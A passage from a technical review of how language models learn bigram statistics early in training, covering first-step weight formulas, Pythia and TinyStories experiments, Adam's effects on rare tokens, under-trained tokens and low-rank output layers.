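The model in the theorem also differs from real ones in that it should learn token frequencies after bigrams, not before them. This is because the averaged context, which can act as the common component m from which a model learns frequencies, reaches the logits only with the factor (sη)³/2. The theorem leaves out the random MLP layers that can supply m before training starts, so it can't explain the frequency phase.

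### The context mapping

What the value matrices learn depends on a second table, which Im and colleagues call the context mapping. It records which tokens tend to occur anywhere before a given token, so a "pond" twenty words before "fish" counts as much as one directly before it. At each position where "fish" comes next, some share of the preceding tokens is "pond". The entry for "fish" and "pond" is the sum of these shares divided by the number of positions in the whole corpus, minus a term that centres the table so that the entries for "pond" sum to zero over all possible next tokens.

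In TinyStories, the tokens with high entries for "fish" include "pond", "lake", "water" and "boat". For "birds" they include "tree", "nest" and "sky". These tokens are related to "fish" and "birds" by topic, whereas the words that B groups together tend to share a grammatical role.

The early value matrix combines the context mapping with B. When "pond" occurs in the context, the attention layer adds a mixture of the unembedding vectors of tokens that tend to come later in texts with "pond", such as "fish". This raises the logits of "fish" and other tokens with similar predecessors. The attention weights then begin to increase for the earlier tokens whose contributions best predict what comes next. All layers start with the same formula, so any differences in their roles must develop later.

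### A small model trained to match

Im and colleagues tested the theorem on a three-layer model of the same design. They trained it on 65,536 sequences from TinyStories, with the 3,000 most common words as its vocabulary. Their setup departed from the theory only in using batches of 2,048 sequences, so each epoch, or pass through the data, took 32 steps.

The cosine of the angle between each learned matrix and its formula, with both treated as long vectors, measures how closely they match. At a learning rate of 0.005, the lowest cosine at any point in 100 epochs was 0.998 for the output matrix and above 0.999 for the values and the attention weights. A version with a byte-pair vocabulary of 10,000 tokens gave nearly the same figures over 10 epochs.

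A hundred epochs are 3,200 steps, far more than the five steps the theorem covers, but the learning rate was so low that the weights cannot have moved very far. In a second run, with a learning rate of 0.05, the weights moved about as far in the first 10 epochs as they had in all 100 epochs of the first run.

The second run is therefore more informative. After 30 epochs, the cosines of all the matrices were still at least 0.9. After 100 epochs, they were above 0.7, and the loss had dropped from 8.00 to 5.35. This is a drop in perplexity from 3,000 equally likely options to about 210, which is still poor for simple children's stories. So the formula remained a fair description of the weights well after the predictions had stopped being uniform, but this run doesn't show that it holds until the model is good.

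A cosine of 0.7 means that about half of a matrix's squared length lies along the prediction. The cosine does not depend on the matrix's overall length, so it does not test the factor sη. The most common predecessors dominate the cosine because it depends on products of entries. If one word is a hundred times as common as another and their successors are equally predictable, the more common word's row contributes 10,000 times as much to the squared length of B. The output layer could therefore have quite wrong entries for most rare words and still reach a cosine of 0.998.

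In the four-token language from earlier, the output matrix has a cosine of 0.993 with B after two steps with η = 12. After 1,000 steps the cosine is still 0.96, although the model is by then an almost perfect bigram model and the frequency factor P(a) has nearly vanished from its logits. Word frequencies in real text are much more uneven, so the cosine should fall further there as the weights approach the logarithmic bigram table. Further bigram learning may explain some of the fall to 0.7, but it is hard to tell how much because Im and colleagues did not compare the weights with log P(b|a).

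They also removed the predicted component from one matrix at a time, in the model trained at the higher rate, and measured the loss again:

| Component removed from | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.35 |
| Attention weights of one layer | 5.35 to 5.36 |
| Value matrix of one layer | 6.19 to 6.53 |
| Output matrix | 8.29 |

Removing the bigram component from the output layer makes the model's predictions worse than uniform guessing, which has a loss of 8.01. The order of the three effects agrees with the powers of η. However, removing half or more of a matrix often does damage regardless of what is removed, and the experiment had no control that removed an equally large, unrelated component. The attention result is easier to interpret because deleting that much of one layer's attention weights had almost no effect. After 100 epochs, the model still depended very little on where any single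 layer attended, but it did depend on the values, perhaps because the averaged context had begun to supply word frequencies.

### The comparison with Pythia

The agreement in the small model is strong partly because Im and colleagues built it to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Pythia satisfies few of them. Its layers contain MLPs alongside the attention, and its designers trained it with Adam (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*). The 1.4-billion-parameter version that Im and colleagues chose has a width of 2,048, so the embeddings of its roughly 50,000 tokens can't all be at right angles. Its weight matrices are not tables of token pairs, so one can't compare them directly with B.

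Im and colleagues therefore compared patterns of similarity. They fed the model each token on its own and recorded the output vector of each of the 24 layers. They then computed the covariance of every pair of tokens, which is large and positive when the two tokens' vectors differ from the average in similar ways. They did the same with the vectors that the value-matrix formula assigns to the tokens, using statistics from 100,000 OpenWebText documents. They then took the cosine between the two tables of covariances. For attention, they combined the weights of all the heads (separate attention calculations that run side by side) in a layer and compared them with the attention formula in a similar way.

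They report very strong agreement early in training, in every layer for the token vectors and in every layer but the first for attention. The match then weakened gradually, starting in the earlier layers. Statistics from FineWeb gave very similar results. Leaving out each layer's MLP output made little difference except in the first layer, so the first MLP seems to produce much of the structure that the theory attributes to the value matrices. They examined individual heads in three layers, and the heads began to differ from one another soonest in the middle one, layer 13.

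The checkpoints in this comparison run from step 1 to step 512, the first 0.4% of Pythia's training, so the drift begins very early. Belrose and colleagues found that Pythia's loss on bigram text was lowest between steps 64 and 256, within the same period.

This is evidence that something like the theory's associations forms in an ordinary transformer, but it is only indirect evidence about the output layer. The test compared vectors from the layers with the formula for the value matrices, rather than the unembedding matrix with B. Rotating all the vectors together also leaves a similarity table unchanged, so a match does not show that the vectors point in the directions the theory predicts. And a few broad divisions among tokens can dominate the table, so the cosine may be high even when the finer associations are wrong.

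The formula should be directly testable on Pythia, which has separate input and output matrices and public checkpoints for the starting weights and steps 1, 2 and 4. One could use the starting weights and a sample of the training text to compute the predicted update of every unembedding vector, then compare it with how that vector moved.

By the end of training, the simplest version of the formula no longer works. The product of Pythia 1B's embedding and unembedding matrices does not reproduce bigram predictions. But *Bigram Subnetworks* found that inserting a fitted linear transformation between the two matrices recovers these predictions with a correlation above 0.90.

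### When the output vectors take on linguistic structure

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied the unembedding vectors themselves in Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. It described every token's vector at 32 checkpoints as a sum of a few directions, which could strengthen, fade or rotate during training. In all three models, these directions changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600.

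During the same period, simple linear classifiers became able to identify a token's broad category of meaning, such as nouns for animals, from its unembedding vector. He and colleagues trained these classifiers on 35 categories from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. The reorganisation starts roughly where Im and colleagues' comparison stops, which is consistent with the output layer ceasing to follow the first-step formula at about this point. But He and colleagues did not compare the vectors with B, and the formula would also give some words of the same category similar vectors.

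He and colleagues also found that the output layer can lag behind the rest of the network. After "The keys to the cabinet", the 1-billion-parameter model at step 1,000 gave "is" a higher probability than "are", as one would expect from a bigram table after "cabinet". When they applied the output layer from the end of training to the same hidden state, "are" became more probable. So when a model's predictions look like bigrams, its hidden states may already contain more than bigram statistics.

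Similarities of meaning and grammar took longer to settle. In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) followed the input and output vectors of two larger models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, through 339 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint, they measured the distances between the vectors of many pairs of words, then correlated these distances with people's ratings of the words' similarity and with grammatical classifications such as part of speech.

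In Pythia, the correlation with the similarity ratings came close to its final value within 10,000 steps, or 7% of training. The correlations with most of the grammatical classifications peaked at around 15% of training and then fell slightly. The results for OLMo were similar, except that the correlation with part of speech kept rising. The output vectors behaved much like the input vectors.

These times are far later than the 512 steps of the Pythia comparison. This need not conflict with the WordNet result, because a classifier can find a category in a few directions long before that category affects the overall distances between vectors. But the first-step formula can explain at most the beginning of this structure, since most of the change that Papadimitriou and Prince measured happened after the model had learned to use more than bigrams.

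Still, the kind of similarity they found is what we would expect if neighbouring words shape the vectors. At the end of training, the distances between Pythia's input vectors correlated at 0.56 with ratings of similarity (such as between "car" and "truck"), but only at 0.21 with ratings of relatedness (such as between "car" and "road"). "Car" and "truck" occur next to the same words, whereas "car" and "road" occur in the same passages, which would bring them together in the context mapping but not in B.

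The vectors of frequent words settled first. Papadimitriou and Prince divided the 1,000 most common words into ten groups by frequency and tracked how soon the distances between vectors within each group approached their final values. The top 100 words were clearly the fastest, even compared with the next 100. By the end of training, the distances among the top 100 no longer correlated with their random initial values, while those among most of the less common words still did. However, each occurrence of a rare word changed its vector more than each occurrence of a frequent word did.

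The first-step formula also makes frequent tokens move sooner, since the pull on u_b is proportional to P(b). The parallel with Pythia is loose, because Pythia's optimiser rescales the updates. Grammatical words such as "of" also settled earlier than nouns and verbs, but they are so common that Papadimitriou and Prince could not separate the effect of grammar from that of frequency.

The vectors kept moving after the grammatical correlations had peaked. The distances among the input vectors most resembled those among the output vectors about 15% of the way through training, especially for common words, and then resembled them less. Between step 20,000 and the end of training, the pairs of input vectors that moved closest together were mostly those for rare technical nouns and their plurals, such as "redshift" and "redshifts" or "qubit" and "qubits".

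## How does the optimiser change what is learned first?

Plain gradient descent learns what follows common tokens long before it learns what follows rare ones. Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, narrows this gap because it rescales the step for each weight separately. As side effects, the rescaling moves all the unembedding vectors in a common direction and can leave rare tokens with too little probability.

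### Gradient descent on a bigram table

Kunstner and Bach calculated how fast a linear bigram model learns. The model is a V-by-V table whose entry W_ab should come to equal P(b|a). It has no softmax and minimises squared error, and each step uses exact averages over the whole corpus, without the noise of random batches. A step of gradient descent changes an entry by

ηP(a)(P(b|a) − W_ab)

so the error of every entry in row a shrinks by the factor 1 − ηP(a). In effect, each predecessor has its own learning rate, proportional to its frequency.

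One can't simply raise η to help the rare rows. If ηP(a) exceeds 2 for the most common token, the row for that token overshoots further at every step. With η equal to 1/P(a) for that token, its row is exactly right after one step. Under Zipf's law, the k-th most common predecessor is 1/k as frequent, so the share of its error that remains after t steps is (1 − 1/k)^t:

| Rank of the predecessor | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
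|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00003 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | about 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

After t steps, gradient descent has learned roughly the t most common rows. This is a problem for text because so much of it consists of less common tokens. If GPT-2's vocabulary followed Zipf's law exactly, tokens beyond rank 1,000 would make up about a third of the corpus.

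The number of steps needed to bring the excess loss down to a fraction ε of its starting value grows as V^(1−ε). A rough model is therefore cheap, but an accurate one takes almost as many steps as there are tokens. For a vocabulary of 50,257, the formula gives about 110 steps to halve the excess loss and about 8,500 to cut it to a tenth. (It describes the limit of very large vocabularies, so these figures are approximate.)

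Kunstner and Bach compared this with sign descent, a simple stand-in for Adam that moves every entry by the same amount η in whichever direction lowers the loss. The frequency P(a) affects only the size of the gradient, not its sign, so common and rare rows learn at the same speed. However, each entry ends up oscillating around its target with an error of about η/2. A row has V entries, so its total squared error is about Vη²/4. To keep that small, η has to shrink as 1/√V, and the largest entries then need about √V times as many steps to reach their targets.

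The number of steps therefore grows as √V, and reducing the excess loss to a tenth takes about 260 steps instead of 8,500. Both growth rates also held for bigram tables from OpenWebText with up to 32,000 tokens. The advantage depends on the heavy tail, though. If frequencies fell as 1/k² instead of 1/k, gradient descent would need no extra steps for a larger vocabulary, while the number of steps for sign descent would still grow as √V.

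### Rare successors

In the squared-error model, only the predecessor's frequency affects the speed of learning. With a softmax, the model also learns rare successors slowly. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (Yadav, Xie and Li, 2025) proves this for a model with one logit per token and no input, which can learn only the unigram distribution. Gradient descent changes the logit of b by η(P(b) − p(b)), which is small for a rare token because both probabilities are tiny.

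If token frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, the token at rank 10,000 is twice as common as the token at rank 20,000, so their logits should end up log 2, or 0.69, apart. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a learning rate of η = 2, gradient descent widens the gap by at most 0.0000088 per step, so it needs at least 79,000 steps to reach 0.69. For sign descent, Yadav and colleagues prove that the number of steps grows only as the square of log V, where V is the vocabulary size, apart from even slower-growing factors.

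They also simplified a one-layer transformer in stages. They first trained only the output layer, then removed attention, which left a bigram model, and finally gave all tokens the same embedding, which left a unigram model. Sign descent beat gradient descent at every stage. In the unigram model, gradient descent was faster at first but then levelled off above the lowest possible loss.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, had found the same pattern in the smallest GPT-2 model. They sorted the target tokens by frequency and split them into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the text. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, whereas Adam improved on all ten.

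The effect was also reproduced with images instead of language, to check that uneven frequencies were the cause. The experiment used a standard set of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 images per digit, and added roughly 10,000 new classes with five images each. Gradient descent and Adam both learned the original set perfectly. On the extended set, Adam learned both the common and the rare classes, but gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare ones, which made up half the data.

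### Adam's first step

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient (m) and squared gradient (v), and each step changes the weight by −ηm/√v. On the first step, after Adam corrects for starting both averages at zero, m equals the current gradient g and v equals g². The ratio g/√(g²) is +1 or −1, so every weight moves by η, except those whose gradient is about as small as the tiny constant Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) gives this derivation as its reason for using plain gradient descent in experiments that measure how much individual tokens contribute to an update.

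If the embeddings are one-hot, each entry of u_b belongs to a single predecessor, and Adam's first step replaces each entry of B with its sign. The update then depends only on whether b follows a more or less often than one time in V. In the four-token language from earlier, this step with η = 1 gives "ran" a probability of 0.71 after "cat" and "the" a probability of 0.71 after "ran". Gradient descent gave 0.71 and 0.95, which differ because "ran" is twice as common as "cat". With η = 3, a single sign step brings the average loss to 0.237, just above the bigram entropy of 0.231.

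It works this well only because all successors of a token in that language are equally likely. In English, it would give a word that follows " the" one time in ten the same logit as a word that follows it one time in a thousand.

Real embeddings are dense, which changes what the sign step discards. Each entry of the gradient for u_b is now a sum over all of b's predecessors, and Adam takes the sign only after the sum. Common predecessors still dominate that sum. If the embeddings have normally distributed entries, the signs have a cosine of √(2/π), about 0.80, with the original gradient, so the direction of the update mostly survives. Ignoring the centring term, the logit of b after a is roughly proportional to

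P(a|b) / √(Σ_a' P(a'|b)²)

In a dense model, Adam's first update for a successor token b depends on the mixture of tokens that precede b, but not on P(b), the frequency of b itself. Adam's first step therefore mainly removes the influence of that frequency. Two nouns with the same predecessors get the same update even if one is a thousand times as common.

The same is true along m, the component that hidden states share and that carries word frequencies. Gradient descent moves each token b along m in proportion to P(b) − 1/V, while a sign step moves every token about equally far, some forwards and some backwards. The sign step would therefore record which tokens are more common than average but not by how much. Coordinate 275 in Dial's run showed this pattern after one step.

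### Later steps and batch noise

After the first step, Adam's two averages combine gradients from different batches. The gradients partly cancel in m, but their squares can't cancel in v, so a weight moves at nearly full speed only if its gradient is consistent from batch to batch. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta, 2026) works out what this implies for a table of bigram logits with a softmax.

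Suppose the pair "a followed by b" makes up a share q of all adjacent pairs, and b follows a much more often than chance. In a batch of n pairs, the gradient for the logit of b after a has a mean of about q and a standard deviation of about √(q/n), so the signal-to-noise ratio is about √(qn). While this ratio is small, Adam moves the logit by about η√(qn) per step, where η is the learning rate. A pair that is 100 times rarer therefore takes 10 times as long to learn under Adam, compared with 100 times as long under gradient descent. Once the pair appears several times in most batches, Adam behaves much like sign descent, and the pair's frequency hardly affects how fast it is learned.

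How evenly Adam learns therefore depends on batch size. In the earlier example, "Barack Obama" would appear about 18 times in a Pythia batch, but would be missing from most of the much smaller batches used by Chang and colleagues.

Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta tested the argument on artificial languages with vocabularies of at most 512 tokens. When each token had only a few possible successors, the time to learn the bigrams with Adam grew roughly as √V, where V is the vocabulary size. They calculated that it would grow as V with gradient descent. When the successors were spread widely, so that each was only slightly more or less likely than chance, the time grew as V with Adam, compared with a calculated V² for gradient descent. The time grew at about the same rate in small transformers as in the plain table, although the transformers' batches were too large for the derivation to apply strictly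 when each token had few successors.

Pure sign descent is more sensitive to noise than gradient descent, because it takes a full-sized step even when the gradient is mostly noise. In Yadav and colleagues' unigram model with 10,000 tokens, sign descent ended with a higher loss than gradient descent at batch sizes of 64 and 1,024, and a lower loss only at 32,768.

### The common shift

The updates to the unembedding vectors sum to zero under gradient descent but not under Adam, so Adam moves the average vector. This common shift is separate from the direction shared by tokens that follow " the", which both optimisers produce.

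Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that, in their models, Adam's average squared gradient for a token's vector was roughly proportional to the token's frequency. Adam divides by the square root of this average, so if one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, Adam magnifies its updates about 100 times more. Most of a rare token's updates push its vector slightly away from hidden states where another token was correct. Once magnified, these pushes outweigh the pulls on common tokens, and the average token vector drifts away from the typical hidden state.

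They then changed Adam so that all tokens share one value of v, the average over the vocabulary. This method, Coupled Adam, makes the updates cancel again. They applied it only to the embeddings and compared it with standard Adam:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, Adam | Loss, Coupled Adam | Shift, Adam | Shift, Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 20B | 3.03 | 2.97 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
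| 760M | 20B | 2.68 | 2.65 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 2.6B | 52B | 2.257 | 2.273 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 2.6B | 210B | 2.131 | 2.129 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

The shift is the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. Coupled Adam nearly removes it in the small models. Its effect on the loss is much less clear. With Coupled Adam, the large models did slightly worse on the smaller amount of data and practically tied on the larger amount, and these results come from single runs.

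The vectors themselves changed a lot. In the 125-million-parameter model, the correlation between the cosine of two words' vectors and people's ratings of the words' similarity or relatedness rose from 0.05 to 0.57. Part of this gain may be an artefact of measuring cosines from the origin, because a large shift shared by all the vectors makes every pair look alike.

The first-step formula for gradient descent predicts longer vectors for frequent tokens, since the pull on u_b is proportional to P(b). With standard Adam, frequent tokens instead tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones (a correlation of −0.66 between length and frequency). Coupled Adam, which shares v, restored the predicted pattern (a correlation of 0.77).

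They also trained the smallest model's embeddings using gradient descent with momentum, and the rest of the model using Adam. With the learning rate for the embeddings raised by a factor of 400, the loss on 20 billion tokens was 3.00, slightly better than standard Adam's 3.03. With 5 billion tokens it was slightly worse, at 3.17 against 3.14. This is a little surprising because gradient descent failed on rare tokens in other experiments. The difference may be that the other layers in those experiments either used gradient descent too or did not learn at all, while here Adam trained them, so they could adapt to whatever the embeddings had learned.

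### Does the shift matter?

If the output layer has its own matrix and no weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), the shift does not change the predictions in exact arithmetic. Adding the same vector to every u_b adds the same number to every logit, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Kar (2026) makes this point in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* and concludes that the shift is the less important of Adam's two effects on the output layer.

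Computers round, however, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) repeats an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten logits of 128. The first token should get a probability of 0.142, but it gets 0.091 if the computer rounds its logit to 128. Since the average logit is the dot product of the average unembedding vector with h, a large shift can make all the logits large enough for such errors to occur.

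Their remedy, centring, subtracts the average unembedding vector from every unembedding vector after each training step. They trained models with 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates, some high enough to break ordinary training, and measured how far the loss was above its best value, averaged over the learning rates. Without weight tying, this gap was 0.31 to 0.51 nats for ordinary training and 0.03 to 0.06 with centring. A penalty on the softmax's denominator, which is a common remedy, gave 0.03 to 0.24. Limiting the logits directly worked about as well as centring, so the benefit evidently comes from keeping the logits small.

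Kar also worked out which other optimisers keep the average fixed. Momentum does, as do Shampoo and Muon, two newer methods that rescale whole matrices instead of single entries. Adafactor and Lion change the average and, like Adam, treat entries differently according to their gradients. In a test with 512 classes, the average changed only by rounding error under momentum, Shampoo and Muon.

### Too little probability for rare tokens

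The effect that Kar considers more important does change predictions, and centring does not remove it. A rare token's logit gets a weak push down on most steps and a strong pull up on the few steps where the token occurs. Under gradient descent, these balance when the token's average predicted probability equals its frequency. Under Adam, v jumps when the token occurs, so Adam divides the strong pull by a large number. As v decays during the long gap that follows, Adam divides the weak pushes by smaller and smaller numbers, so the pushes and pulls balance at a lower probability.

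For RMSProp, which is Adam without the averaging of gradients, Kar solved the case of a token that appears at regular intervals. If κ is the interval divided by the memory of v, both in steps, the token's final probability is its true frequency times

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

A common setting gives v a memory of about 20 steps. A token that appears once in 20 steps then ends up with 77% of the probability it should have, compared with 22% for a token that appears once in 100 steps and about 3% for one that appears once in 200. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks the pushes and pulls alike. When tokens arrived at random times instead of regular ones, the shortfall for the rarest tokens was even larger than the formula gives.

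This should rarely matter in large training runs. With 2 million tokens per batch and the same memory, only tokens rarer than about one in 40 million appear less than once in 20 steps. It could matter more in fine-tuning, where batches are small.

Kar tested the prediction on a small network trained on artificial text from a known bigram table, so the distance from the true table was measurable:

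| Optimiser | KL divergence from the true table (nats) | Predicted probability of rare tokens, relative to their frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.094 | 80% |
| Coupled Adam, memory of 20 steps | 0.124 | 84% |
| Adam, memory of 1,000 steps | 0.159 | 94% |
| Adam, memory of 20 steps | 0.228 | 7% |

Gradient descent came closest to the bigram table here, although the results on speed would suggest the opposite. An optimiser can learn rare tokens quickly and still converge to the wrong solution. But the shortfall can't explain the whole difference, because Adam with the longer memory treated rare tokens almost correctly and still had a higher divergence than gradient descent. The network went through its 520,000 training pairs about ten times, so it may have memorised more of them with the faster optimisers.

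### Tokens that never occur

Training only ever lowers the logit of a token that never occurs in the data. Under gradient descent, each decrease is proportional to the token's predicted probability p(b), so the logit falls ever more slowly as the token becomes less likely, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Kar proves that in a unigram model, sign descent instead lowers the logit of an absent token by exactly the learning rate η at every step, without limit. In the small network, the unused tokens ended with a typical probability of about one in 700,000 under gradient descent and one in 800 billion under Adam with the short memory.

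The unembedding vectors of absent tokens share a direction that helps identify them. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, averaged the vectors of tokens that certainly never occurred, such as reserved placeholders, and ranked the other tokens by how closely theirs aligned with this average. They suggest that the model uses this direction, since a constant component of the hidden state along it gives all unused tokens very negative logits at once. *MUTANT* (2025) added dummy tokens to a vocabulary to serve as the reference.

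For models with separate input embeddings, Land and Bartolo instead ranked tokens by the length of their input vectors, which stay short for tokens that never appear in training. They then prompted each model to repeat the 2% of its tokens ranked most likely to be under-trained, and counted a token as under-trained if its probability never reached 1%. Typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary failed this test.

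Many of these tokens exist because the tokeniser was trained on different text than the model. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokeniser but different training data, had 200 confirmed cases, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", compared with 67 in the largest GPT-2. Pythia 6.7B, which was trained on the Pile, as was its tokeniser, had 14. In OLMo 7B, whose training text is public, a token's similarity to the unused tokens correlated with how often it occurred in that text. This held for tokens of all frequencies, not just the rarest.

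## How does a narrow output layer hold bigrams for a whole vocabulary?

A narrow output layer holds bigrams only approximately. A bigram table for GPT-2's vocabulary has about 2.5 billion cells, and a model of width d can produce only tables of rank d or less. The approximation can still be close, because many tokens share the same broad patterns of successors and because small errors in most cells have little effect after the softmax.

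The rank of a table is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows. In a language model, the row for token a contains the dot products of the hidden state with all V unembedding vectors. The hidden state has d entries, so each row is a weighted sum of d fixed patterns, one per coordinate, and only the weights differ between predecessors. The smallest GPT-2 therefore builds 50,257 rows from 768 patterns. The layers in between can turn e_a into a more useful hidden state (the first MLP layer can store bigram knowledge this way), but they don't remove this limit because that state still has only d entries.

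*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that a model with a width of 2 can give every token's most likely successor its correct probability, to any precision. The proof places the unembedding vectors on a circle and points each hidden state at the vector of the right token. The longer the hidden state, the higher that token's probability. This is impractical for a large vocabulary because neighbouring vectors are extremely close together. With 50,257 unembedding vectors of length 1, a hidden state needs a length of about 640 million to put the right token's logit 5 above those of its nearest neighbours.

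### Splitting a table into patterns

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a bigram table as a sum of components. Each component assigns one number to every predecessor and one to every successor. It adds to each cell the product of the cell's two numbers and a strength called the singular value. Keeping the d components with the largest singular values gives the rank-d approximation with the smallest total squared error.

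Here is a small table of invented logits:

| Current token | world | friend | go | see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| my | 1 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| to | −2 | −2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| could | −2 | −2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The first component, with a singular value of 8, adds 2 wherever a noun follows "the" or "my" or a verb follows "to" or "could", and subtracts 2 everywhere else. The second, with a singular value of 2, records that "world" follows "the" more often than "my", while "friend" follows "my" more often than "the". The third, with a singular value of 1, does the same for the verbs. These three components reproduce the table exactly, so its rank is 3.

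A model of width 1 can store only the first component. The embeddings of "the" and "my" would be √2 and those of "to" and "could" −√2. In the output layer, the nouns would be √2 and the verbs −√2. This captures 93% of the table's squared size (64 out of 69). But the model would give "world" and "friend" the same probability after "the", while the table makes "world" about seven times as likely. Adding a second coordinate would correct this error.

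In a large table, the largest SVD components capture broad word classes because many cells share the same pattern. If 20 predecessors each raise the logits of the same 2,000 successors by 1, the singular value of that pattern is √(20 × 2,000), or 200. A single unusual pair with a logit of 10 adds a component with a singular value of only about 10. Truncating the SVD at a few hundred components would therefore keep the nouns after "the" but lose "Obama" after "Barack".

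### Why a model need not lose the unusual pairs

Small errors spread over the whole vocabulary barely affect cross-entropy, so squared error is a poor guide here. Suppose the unembedding vectors are random, with length 1 and width 768, and the embedding of "Barack" is 13 times the unembedding vector of "Obama". "Obama" then has a logit of 13. Every other token gets a small random logit, typically about 0.47 in size, because its vector overlaps slightly with that of "Obama". The probability of "Obama" is 0.89, compared with 0.90 if there were no overlaps.

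The same choice gives a large squared error. The squares of the 50,256 small errors add up to about V/d ≈ 65 times the square of the one correct logit. Truncated SVD would therefore drop a pair that a trained model can store with almost no increase in loss.

This works only for tokens with few likely successors. If a token a has n successors that all need the same logit, adding up their unembedding vectors produces errors about √(n/d) times as large as that logit. At a width of d = 768, the errors are as large as the signal once a has 768 such successors, and " the" has thousands. For such tokens, the model needs patterns that many successors share. A narrow layer is therefore probably worst at representing the irregular preferences of common predecessors, such as how much more often "the" is followed by "world" than by "friend", rather than the strongest isolated pairs.

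### Word vectors as compressed tables

The link between word vectors and compressed tables is older than the transformer. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, analysed word2vec, a program that was then the standard way to produce word vectors. It learns one vector for each word and another for each context word, and trains them to tell real pairs from random ones. For each real pair there are k random pairs. Seeing a real pair pushes the dot product of its two vectors up, and drawing the same pair at random pushes it down. With enough dimensions, the two pushes balance when the dot product equals

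log [P(w, c) / (P(w)P(c))] − log k

where w is the word and c the context word. The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than their frequencies alone would predict.

Levy and Goldberg derive log P(w|c) − log k for noise-contrastive estimation, a related training method. If the context is just the preceding token, this is the logit table of the ideal zero-layer transformer. The PMI table is the same table with the log word frequencies, log P(w), subtracted.

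They also measured how much a limited width worsens the fit. On English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words and a context of two words on each side, they compared word2vec with a truncated SVD of the PMI table (with negative values set to zero). At a width of 1,000, with one random pair per real pair, word2vec came within 7.4% of the optimum of its training objective, while the SVD was 24.2% away. At a width of 100, the SVD was slightly closer. Word2vec gives more weight to frequent pairs, whereas the SVD weights all cells equally. These results support the idea that a trained model can reach a lower loss than the best squared-error approximation, at least when it is wide enough.

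Strong components depend on many word pairs at once and hardly at all on any single pair. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) builds on a result that word2vec-type models learn the strongest components of a normalised table close to PMI. In such models, the vectors of the twelve months form a circle. At moderate widths, the circle survives the removal of every sentence that mentions two months together, because many other words also vary with the season.

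In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words close together in WordNet's tree of categories also tend to occur together in text. They prove that, in an idealised tree, the leading components separate broad branches before narrow ones. In their main example, one component separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The model's width determines how many of these components it captures, in that order. Word2vec vectors and the unembedding vectors of Google's Gemma 2B both matched the prediction much better than shuffled data did.

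Their table counts which words occur *near* each other, and they tested only nouns. The broadest divisions in B should be grammatical instead. Gemma 2B was also fully trained, so the match doesn't show when its vectors developed this structure.

### Which patterns a model learns first

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, derive an order of learning for next-token prediction. They assume that training can adjust each context's hidden state vector freely, rather than modeling the layers that compute it. A context can be several tokens long, so the bigram table is the special case in which every context is one token.

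They work mainly with the support matrix, which has a 1 wherever a token ever follows a context and a 0 elsewhere. They centre it by subtracting each context's average. If a share s of the vocabulary can follow a context, its entries become 1 − s for the tokens that follow it and −s for the rest. B is centred in the same way, but the support matrix records only whether a pair ever occurs, while B also records how common the predecessor is and how often each successor follows it.

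The centred support matrix matters if training continues indefinitely. Because the logits of successors that never occur keep falling, the distinction between possible and impossible successors eventually outweighs everything else. The earlier paper *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* showed that the word and context vectors then line up with the components of a table that depends only on the support. The centred support matrix closely approximates that table, though this has been proved only for symmetric cases. A model in its bigram phase is far from this limit.

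The order of learning can be derived in a simpler version of the problem that uses squared error instead of cross-entropy. There, the model fits the centred support matrix with the product of word vectors and context vectors, all of which start very small. The gradient of each is proportional to the other, so they grow slowly at first and then faster. Component k, with singular value σ_k, stays near zero for a time proportional to 1/σ_k and then rises quickly to its full size, so a component twice as strong appears in half the time.

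The equations come from *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), which uses them to explain how a network can learn to separate animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. The paper also shows that this order depends on having two layers that learn together. In a single-layer network, all components approach their final values at about the same time.

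When the output layer starts at zero, the first training step works as it would in a single-layer model, so it learns no component faster than another relative to its size in B. Broad patterns dominate the result only because they are larger in B. The model can start learning broad patterns before fine ones only from the second step on, when the hidden states also begin to learn.

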